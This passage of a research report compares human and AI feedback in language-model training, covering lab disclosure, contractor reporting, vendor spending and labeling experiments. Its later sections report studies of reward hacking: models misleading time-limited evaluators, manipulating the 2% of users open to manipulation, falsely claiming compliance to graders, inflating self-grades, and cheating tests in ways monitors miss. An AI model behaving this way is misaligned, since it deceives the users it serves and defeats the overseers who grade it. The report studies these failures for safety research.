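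Anthropic also argued that naming the sources of licensed data would not necessarily make development more responsible. The same could be true of naming annotation vendors. Knowing the feedback mix has a more specific use in research on rater exploitation.

Wan and colleagues argue that transparency supports corporate governance, reduces harm and promotes competition, but that market forces alone are unlikely to produce it for many of the topics companies keep hidden. The timing of the EU summaries supports their claim about market forces. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than the frontier labs do and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value documentation more than consumers do, and it has less to lose by revealing how it trains its models.

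In Europe, much of the pressure for disclosure has come from people concerned with copyright and privacy. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* mentions text and data protected by law among the content that the summaries should make more transparent. An author who wants to know whether a model trained on her book needs details of datasets and crawled websites, but she has little reason to care who ranked the model's answers. This probably explains why the template has many fields for datasets and web crawling but none for raters or rewards. The omission may be due less to successful lobbying for secrecy than to how few people asked for the information.

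## Evidence from contractors, vendors and spending

Human feedback needs a large workforce, so it is harder to keep secret than a reward formula. Contractors talk to reporters and leak their instructions, and the vendors that hire them share revenue figures with investors. This evidence confirms that people still judge frontier models' answers, a fact the labs often leave out of their own accounts of training. It shows much less about how many of those judgments are used in training, or whether a person or an AI made each one.

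### People who rate ChatGPT's answers

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. Project Lily is OpenAI's codename for the work. Cox relied on leaked internal documents, real prompts and a person who works with the prompts.

The documents show that OpenAI used contract raters to train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Users' thumbs-up ratings had probably encouraged the sycophancy in 2025.

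Other labs also use human review. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does so to improve its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic limits this review to users who switch on a setting, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

As with Anthropic's "preference selection", this evidence doesn't show whether the ratings train a reward model or serve some other purpose. Each score rates a single reply rather than comparing two, but a developer can derive a comparison from the scores of two replies to the same prompt.

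Eight days after the first article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on more internal documents and three contractors from various OpenAI projects. According to one document, some such projects have more than ten thousand workers. Some of these workers review other contractors' work, so the figure is not a count of raters.

The number of labels would be uncertain even if the exact number of raters were known, because the pace of work varies so much. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report on the thousands of people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers, one of whom described dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each. At that pace, a person could finish 48 tasks in eight hours. If every task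 were a comparison of answers, 300 people working 250 days a year would produce 3.6 million comparisons, and 10,000 people would produce 120 million.

### When human raters use AI

Some contractors use chatbots to do their work. Two of the three OpenAI contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor Cox interviewed admitted to using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

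These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is, because dismissals include only the people reviewers caught. According to one internal document, reviewers aren't allowed to use AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. Those clues help with a written critique, but a choice between answer A and answer B contains no prose to inspect. AI use is therefore probably hardest to catch in the labels that count toward a lab's label share.

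Measured rates of AI use come from older studies of online crowd work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to summarize abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up the same year found a rate of about 30% among workers given no instructions about AI. The rate fell by about half when researchers asked workers not to use a language model and made it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste.

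Neither study is a guide to how often OpenAI's contractors now use chatbots to do their work. Contractors have less reason to cheat, because comparing two answers takes less effort than writing a summary and they have more to lose than someone doing a single online task. But chatbots have become much better since 2023, which makes cheating more tempting.

Still, even a modest rate would make a lab's own records wrong. If a fraction *a* of the labels it bought as human came from AI, then:

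true human label share = recorded human label share × (1 − a)

If *a* is 30%, the invented lab with 200,000 human comparisons and 2,000,000 AI labels would have a true human share of 6.4% instead of 9.1%. A lab with those numbers reversed would have a share of 64% instead of 91%. The error, in percentage points, is largest for the labs that believe they depend most on people. No disclosure law would fix this, because a lab could publish its ratio in good faith and still be wrong.

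Labels copied from a chatbot can also change what the reward model learns. Suppose careful raters split evenly between a short explanation of opportunity cost and a long one, but 30% of the labels come from a chatbot that always picks the long one. The long answer then wins 65% of the time:

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65

In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score gap of 0.62 in favor of length, although the human raters had no preference.

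A vendor that treats agreement between raters as a sign of quality might keep the people who use AI and drop some of those who don't. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while two people who copied the same chatbot would almost always agree.

### Careless and hostile ratings

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they had either chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers. This is one anonymous person's account, and Cox did not tie it to a particular lab.

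Simple arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. The table shows what happens if 10% of the labels come from someone else.

| Source of the other 10% | Labels that favor A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 80% | 1.39 |
| People who choose at random | 77% | 1.21 |
| People who reverse a careful rater's choice | 74% | 1.05 |

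Both kinds of bad rating weaken the signal, but A still wins. Saboteurs would need to supply more than half of the labels to reverse the result. That would be easier in a narrow specialty, where a lab may have only two or three qualified raters.

The Guardian's account of time pressure bears more directly on rater exploitation than the story of the saboteur. A rater with ten minutes to check a long answer might reward a confident tone or neat formatting, and a model can learn to supply both. A model can't learn to exploit the saboteur's random choices, because nothing in its answers affects them.

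### From comparing answers to writing tasks

Much of the human work that labs buy no longer involves choosing between two answers. Lambert writes that, besides such comparisons, the main uses of human data today are prompts for post-training and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Lambert also expects AI feedback to take over more of the collection of preferences.

Reporting on contractors fits this account. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes project documents in which OpenAI directed people from many fields, including agriculture, commercial flying and music composition, to develop tasks that reflect their real work. A pilot who writes such a task supplies knowledge that the lab may not have, but an AI judge or an automatic check might determine the model's reward for completing it.

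The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four freelance journalists. One labeled flaws in AI-generated videos for Meta. Another spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts, checking Grok's claims and flagging unnatural phrasing. A third anonymized images and annotated text in Urdu and English for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor. The fourth wrote rules for a German startup's news-editing tool. None described comparing answers as their main task. Four people are too few to estimate how common each kind of work is, but their jobs show how varied "training AI" can be.

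Only the first kind of work in the table clearly produces the preference labels that a label share counts.

| Work | What the person produces | Typical use | Human preference label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A choice between answers | Training a reward model, or direct preference optimization | Yes |
| Rating or critique | A score or comment on one answer | Training a reward model, selecting examples, or guiding staff | Sometimes |
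| Demonstration | A good answer to a prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | No |
| Rubric | Criteria for grading answers | Instructions for an AI judge | No |
| Task or test | A problem, often with a way to check the result | Reinforcement learning with an automatic check or AI judge | No |
| Evaluation | A judgment of a finished model | Deciding whether to release it | No |

A shift from the top of the table toward rubrics and tests would lower the share of labels that come from humans without necessarily reducing human influence. A physician who writes one rubric may affect thousands of rollouts, while a comparison is one of many examples used to train a reward model. Mistakes in the rubric would spread just as widely. A model that exploits them is taking advantage of a gap in the written criteria rather than persuading the physician that a bad answer is good.

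### What vendors earn

Mercor's revenue is the clearest evidence of how much labs pay for this work. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in The Information, which had seen a financial document. The summary lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers.

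AI developers therefore paid Mercor alone about $560 million in six months. By June, its revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, so investors seem to expect more growth. Foody also writes that AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it. Mercor has a commercial interest in that claim, but its revenue shows that the labs are still buying human expertise.

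Customer lists are weaker evidence than revenue. Lambert reports that some data companies have publicly listed customers they never worked with. Mercor's list is more credible than most because two of the contractors who described OpenAI projects to Cox worked for Mercor. Even a real contract can end abruptly. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a security breach.

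Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so some of the money it receives does not go to raters. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that the company spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries. "Salaries" must mean the pay of Mercor's own staff, because if it included contractors, inference alone would cost at least twice Mercor's revenue. A lab that pays Mercor for human expertise therefore also helps fund the company's heavy use of AI, perhaps to interview applicants or check contractors' work.

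A vendor's growing revenue doesn't mean that labs are buying more comparisons. If its sales rose from $100 million to $170 million while comparisons fell from 60% of sales to 20%, its income from comparisons would drop from $60 million to $34 million.

Something like this could be happening at Mercor. In July it bought Deeptune, a startup that designs training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices using software. The Chinese summary notes that some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in some settings. People may still build the environments and write the tasks, but automatic checks can supply much of the reward.

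The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The figure is for possible spending, and it doesn't show how much of the money would go to people.

Demand for training data also seems to be spreading. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to sell to Chinese model developers. The published recipes of DeepSeek and Moonshot rely much more on model judges than on human raters. If such companies become large customers, they may mostly want tasks and rubrics.

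Human data is expensive, but computing costs far more. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) uses figures from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent 55% of it, about $9 billion, on compute and infrastructure. Mercor's total income from AI developers over the same period would equal about 6% of that spending.

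The comparison is rough because labs use several other vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, and much of Anthropic's computing serves customers rather than training. Still, the comparison suggests that a leading lab has little financial pressure to eliminate human raters.

### What a billion dollars could buy

A lab's total budget for human data would limit the number of comparisons it could have bought, but only loosely. If B is the budget, f the fraction spent on comparisons and p the price of each one, then:

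number of comparisons = B × f / p

Take an invented budget of $1 billion. Comparisons might account for anywhere from 1% to 50% of it, given how many other kinds of work labs buy. Prices of $1 to $10 fit Lambert's estimates. The lowest count comes from spending 1% at the highest price:

$1 billion × 0.01 / $10 = 1 million

The highest comes from spending half at the lowest price:

$1 billion × 0.5 / $1 = 500 million

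Expert work could reduce the lower limit further. If a lawyer spent half an hour on each comparison at $100 an hour, each comparison would cost at least $50, and the same $10 million would buy at most 200,000 of them.

Labs also don't train on every comparison they buy. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks. At $1 to $10 per comparison, it would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, but teams can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality.

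To turn the count of human labels into a share of all labels, an outsider would also need to know how many came from AI. If the lab generated 100 million AI labels at one cent each, for a total of $1 million, the human share would be anywhere from 1% to 83%. If it spent $100 million on 10 billion AI labels, even 500 million human comparisons would make up less than 5% of the total. AI labels are so cheap that a large change in their number might barely show in the lab's accounts.

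The estimated number of human comparisons ranges from 1 million to 500 million because the share of the budget spent on them varies by a factor of 50 and the price per comparison by a factor of 10. The budget share is the larger uncertainty, so vendors could help outsiders most by breaking down their revenue by type of work. The heavy spending is strong evidence that labs still depend on human work, but without that breakdown it is compatible with almost any human share of the labels.

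## Experiments that replace human labels with AI labels

Labs' heavy spending on human work doesn't show whether they need people to compare answers. Researchers have tested this by training the same model on the same pairs of answers, once with labels from people and once with labels from an AI judge. On some tasks the two versions perform about equally well. This suggests that labs could use AI labels for those tasks, but it doesn't show whether any lab does.

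### Early comparisons

The best-known comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023), which covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. A large model, PaLM 2 L, relabeled pairs of responses from public datasets that people had already compared. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and people judged the results.

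| Result | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. When people compared the two models directly, they chose the one trained with AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies.

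The AI labels didn't have to be very accurate to improve the model. PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed on only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet people preferred summaries from the model trained on the smallest model's labels to the starting model's summaries 68% of the time, probably because random errors partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of labels.

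Lee and colleagues note that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of these summary pairs, which makes the judge's 78% look very good. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are probably easier. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of feedback meaningfully improved the model after a correction for length. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone, though Lee and colleagues thought other ways of combining them might.

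Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) showed in *UltraFeedback* that AI labeling could be done at a large scale. They sampled four answers to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. This produced 340,025 pairs, almost three times as many as the largest human-labeled dataset they compared it with. Human labels for these pairs would have cost about $1.7 million at $5 a pair.

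A reward model trained only on these AI labels predicted human choices with 66.8% accuracy, averaged over four datasets. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised the average to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the three datasets whose training data the researchers had added. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The model seems to have learned from the human labels what particular groups of raters like, rather than how to judge answers better in general. Human labels could still be worth paying for if a lab wants its model to follow the lab's own guidelines.

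### Gains that came from a stronger teacher

Many early recipes first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it with preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined what would happen if GPT-4 provided both the answers and the labels.

For most models first trained on GPT-3.5's answers, further training on GPT-4's feedback raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points. But models trained to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, without any preference labels, did as well or better. Training them further on GPT-4's feedback helped little or not at all. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. In each case, the model that supplied the labels also scored the final models. The result is fairly convincing because this should have favored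 training on feedback.

A simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why. Out of 100 possible answers, a student usually chose ones near the 40th percentile for quality, while its teacher chose ones near the 80th. Preference labels helped the student pick the best of its own answers, but it rarely produced any as good as the teacher's, so copying the teacher worked better.

This matters less for a frontier lab, which has no stronger outside model to copy. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending the result to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. The experiment mainly shows that a gain credited to AI feedback can depend on how weak the starting model was.

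### Sending the hard cases to people

Later studies looked for a mixture that keeps most of the savings. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the labels that an AI judge probably got wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and measure how much higher it scores the answer GPT-4o chose than the one it rejected.
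3. They keep labels with a large positive gap. Where the gap is strongly negative, they reverse the label automatically, and they send the next most doubtful pairs to people.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels they trust most. Then they repeat the process.

Suppose GPT-4o nearly always picks explanations with an example but once chose a bare definition instead. The reward model will have learned the general pattern, so it will score the rejected answer higher, which shows that the label is unusual.

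The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as evaluator, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model.

| Labels used in training | Human share | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 0% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on doubtful pairs | 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels, after corrections by a model | 100% | 55.7% | 60.2% |
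| Original human labels | 100% | 51.0% | 59.4% |

With the same human share, the choice of pairs made a difference of 5.6 points in dialogue.

The last two rows are a reason for caution. Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this study. They used labels from public datasets and, because they thought many were wrong, trained a reward model on them and reversed the 20% to 25% that conflicted with its predictions. The corrected set then served as the human labels. Against the original labels, the advantage of all-human training over GPT-4o shrinks from 6.5 points to 1.8 in dialogue, and from 1.0 to 0.2 in summaries. The corrected labels are also easy for a reward model to learn, so real annotators would probably have to label more than 6% or 7% of the pairs.

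Some human input did seem necessary. In a separate test on dialogue, the reward model's accuracy stayed at about 75% after five rounds of the procedure without human labels, but rose to 88% after five rounds with them. Lambert supports sending hard cases to people, citing this work and *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), in which Miranda and colleagues train a system to route each item to a person or an AI.

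### Correcting a biased judge with a small human sample

Another approach uses a few human labels to measure an AI judge's bias, then subtracts it. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer the longer of two explanations of opportunity cost. Over many pairs, people prefer the longer one 60% of the time, and the AI judge prefers it 70% of the time.

| Labels | Average result | Typical random error (points) | Bias (points) |
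|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human | 60% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 400 AI | 70% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 100,000 AI | 70% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100,000 AI and 400 human, pooled | 70% | 0.1 | 10 |

Adding more AI labels almost eliminates the random error but does not change the bias, and the human labels are too few to shift the pooled average.

The remedy is to have the judge label the 400 human-labeled pairs too:

corrected estimate = AI average on the large sample − (AI average − human average on the small sample)

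Here that gives 70% − (70% − 60%) = 60%. The estimate's precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about the same pair. If they disagree on 12% of pairs, the random error is 1.7 points, about the same as with 870 human labels alone. If they disagree on 25%, as GPT-4o did with the reference labels for dialogue in *RLTHF*, the error is 2.5 points, and the 100,000 AI labels add nothing. A method that gave the judge's labels less weight could still get some use out of them.

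Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to direct preference optimization. In place of an average, they correct the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the large sample − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels on the small sample)

They also weight the small sample to allow for differences in how the two sets of answers were produced. In their summarization test, the judge was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model they had altered to favor long summaries. Its labels matched the reference labels 63% of the time. The table shows how often Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the trained model's summary over one from the dataset.

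| Share of pairs with a reference label | Simple mixture | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| 100% | 81.6% | Not needed |

Training with the correction and 10% reference labels did slightly better than training on a simple mixture with 30%. But even 30% left the model 5 points short of training on reference labels alone. The gains from the correction were smaller at every share when measured with GPT-6 Luna, a second evaluator that had no part in the training.

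Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the reference labels in place of people, so the test shows that the correction can move a model from one AI's preferences toward another's. The researchers also gave the judge its bias deliberately, and natural biases may be harder to correct. The method treats the human labels as the truth, which is a problem for research on rater exploitation because if raters reward flattery and the judge doesn't, the correction will reintroduce the flattery.

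### Are human labels noisier and AI labels more biased?

These studies also allow a rough test of the practitioners' rule of thumb that human labels have more noise and AI labels more bias.

The claim about noise holds up fairly well. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students and six AI judges compare 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. On average, two people agreed on 78.4% of the pairs, two AI judges on 92.7%, and a person and an AI judge on 82.9%, so people agreed with the AI judges more often than with each other.

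The judges could agree because they make the same mistakes. If the three people have a common standard and each departs from it at random, each must follow it 87.7% of the time, since 0.877² + 0.123² = 0.784. By the same reasoning, each judge follows it about 94% of the time. Judges with unrelated errors would agree on 88% of pairs, so the actual 92.7% suggests that they share some errors, though not many. This calculation may overstate people's errors, because they could also declare a tie. The three people were also computer science students judging mostly academic questions, so their choices are a poor guide to what users want from a conversation.

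AI judges' preferences can change with the form of the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scoring two answers separately and choosing between them gave conflicting results in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI judges. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers influenced AI judges, especially small models, so they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

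The claim about bias is harder to test because researchers usually measure an AI judge's bias against human labels, which makes the human bias zero by definition. The harmlessness result in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* partly avoids this problem because new human evaluators rated the finished models. They rated the model trained on AI labels as safer, so in this case the original human labels, whether through noise or bias, were a worse guide to what people care about than the AI labels.

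Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current models. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, agreement with people rose from 63% to 74% to 78% as the judge got larger, so current judges probably make fewer obvious mistakes, but their preferences may not be closer to those of a lab's raters. Xia and colleagues used models from 2026 to supply the reference labels and score the results, but not as the judge being corrected.

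### Why the best ratio doesn't transfer

The best human share in a study depends partly on prices. Return to the judge that disagrees with people on 12% of pairs. For a fixed budget, the most precise corrected estimate comes from this ratio:

human labels / AI labels = √((V_d × price of an AI label) / (V_a × price of a human label))

V_d is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the human label on the same pair, which is 0.11 in this example. V_a is the variance of the judge's labels, which is 0.21. If a human label costs $5, the best human share is about 9% when an AI label costs ten cents, 3% when it costs one cent, and 1% when it costs a tenth of a cent. If the judge disagreed with people on 25% of pairs, AI labels would add nothing under this simple correction, and the best human share would be 100%.

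*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related choice, between expensive true answers and cheaper human judgments of which AI answer is closer to the truth. The cheaper judgments are worth buying if they add enough information for their price. Researchers always need some true answers, because without them the estimate can stay wrong however much data they buy.

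The results also depend on the task and the model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, AI labels did better than human labels for harmless replies and about equally well for summaries. When Sharma and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on each other's preference pairs, Mistral still won about 70% of its comparisons and Llama fewer than 50%, much as they had with their own pairs.

A frontier lab uses different prompts, stronger judges and its own guidelines, and pays prices that outsiders don't know. It also trains for much longer, which gives a model more chances to exploit its judge, and a win rate may not show when this has happened. DeepSeek's and Microsoft AI's very different choices about human labels could therefore both be sensible.

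## Experiments on models that exploit their graders

A model's win rate can rise because its answers have improved or because it has learned what its judge overlooks. To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure of quality that was not used in training, such as an answer key or a large set of hidden tests. Using such measures, researchers have found models exploiting AI judges, automatic checks and reward models trained on human judgments. The tasks and models differ too much between experiments to rank the three by how easily a model can exploit them.

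### Human raters

The best-known experiment on rater exploitation, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), used small models that are now very old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

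In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments. Another learned from a reward model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two models. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelance site Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could write and run their own tests.

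The researchers lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they used automated tests instead. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's roughly 34 tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as highly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

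| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all questions, approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators' verdicts on the model trained with the first reading reward were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

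When checking programs, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. They found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing than the original model's, and its arguments for wrong answers more consistent. Some of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote (three to five per program), although the model had never seen those tests.

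The time limit probably explains part of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would finish less than a fifth of a passage in three minutes. But the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, so giving raters more time may not be enough to prevent the problem.

The model may also have lacked information. Llama 2 normally reads at most 4,096 tokens at once, so unless the researchers extended that limit, it could not have seen all of many passages. If a model can't find the right answer, training can teach it little except how to argue. But when Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards did cause much of the harm.

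The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, because the reward came from an automatic check. It shows that a model trained to pass a few easy tests can also fool people who rely on such tests.

Another study from 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users into giving good ratings and behaved normally with the rest. If manipulation appears in 2% of conversations, a developer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of it.

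In that study, a language model simulated all the users and rated the replies, so the trained models were exploiting AI feedback that imitated human feedback.

Some of the later evidence about human feedback comes from production systems, but neither the withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 nor Microsoft AI's 2026 audit of its human-trained reward model was a controlled test of whether a model learns to exploit raters.

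### AI judges

AI graders can give too much credit to a model that praises its own work. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained language models against several AI graders that use rubrics. One was the most accurate of the graders that compare answers in pairs at picking the preferred answer, but a model trained against it with GRPO learned to assert that its own answers complied with the instructions. After training, the model scored lower than before on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

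Liu and Wang note that AI judges often only read an answer, which makes it hard for them to verify something like a word limit. They also argue that many rubrics are too narrow because the model that writes them looks at sample answers and lists the differences. A requirement that every sample meets, or that every sample breaks, may never make the list. Their own grader writes its rubric from the prompt alone, judges each answer separately, and can run a short program to count words or check a format. It then puts firm requirements ahead of general quality:

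score = number of firm requirements met + (average quality mark out of 100) / 101

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in under 50 words, with an example. A vivid 80-word answer that includes an example and a false claim to be under the limit meets only one requirement, so it scores at most 1 + 100/101, or about 1.99, while a dull answer that meets both scores at least 2.

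Models trained with this grader did better on average than those trained with rubric graders twice its size that compare answers in pairs, most clearly at following instructions. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve its rubric writer, the grader picked the preferred answer more often while its rubrics agreed less with those of experts. A lab that chooses its grader by accuracy on preference benchmarks could therefore end up with one that is worse for training.

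Rosu and Wang (2026) had better results with comparisons in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, which questions another model to find out if it has a hidden bad behavior. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a yes-or-no result on models with a planted behavior. The auditor exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

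The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they used models with nothing to hide in half of the training cases. The comparisons were harder to exploit, and the harmless cases kept false accusations rare. In held-out tests, the trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its investigations became more realistic, although the reward did not directly target realism.

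Comparing answers in pairs worked badly in one study and well in the other. Both fixes made unsupported claims risky, which may matter more than whether the judge sees one answer or two. A program could contradict a false claim about length, and falsely accusing a harmless model carried a penalty.

The same weakness can appear when a model grades itself, as in DeepSeek's recipe. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. In at least one of 60 runs, the model ended up announcing that its answer was complete, well structured and worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the Qwen model, unlike DeepSeek's, had no rubric or human annotations to guide its grading. The result therefore shows that self-grading can fail this way, but not that V4 is likely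 to.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* why judges need to be more reliable in training than in testing. When a judge scores a fixed set of answers, its mistakes only add noise, but in reinforcement learning any systematic mistake rewards the model for producing more of the answers that trigger it.

Their remedy, tested on a model that handles images, is to check as many criteria as possible with programs. If one criterion is that the answer gives the correct time, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct time, because it might copy that instead of reading the answer. It doesn't see the image either, because it might work out the time itself and credit the answer with a time it never stated. An AI judge, which also doesn't see the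 image, handles only the criteria that programs can't check.

In audits, the grader wrongly passed fewer answers under these restrictions. On three sets of training data, the method also raised the model's average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with ordinary verifiable rewards. The judge reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria, but this was measured on a fixed test set, and a model in training can learn to write more of the answers that the judge misgrades.

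How quickly that happens depends on how common the exploit is at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how a behavior spreads during training with GRPO:

rate of change in log-odds ≈ 2k × g × p(1 − p)

Here p is the fraction of rollouts with the behavior, and its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The advantage g is how much the behavior raises the reward, in standard deviations within a group, and k is a constant for the training recipe. If g stays the same, an exploit that starts in 10% of rollouts reaches half of them about eight times as fast as one that starts in 1%. The formula describes behaviors in general, so a specific exploit could spread differently, especially if developers notice it and change the grader.

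### Automatic checks

Models exploit automatic checks too, usually by satisfying a test without doing the task. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the cards for recent frontier models document this behavior, and that it has become more sophisticated as models have improved. A lab can add a monitor that penalizes cheating, but the penalty may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The researchers instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect, though they tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

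### Models that act on what they believe the grader wants

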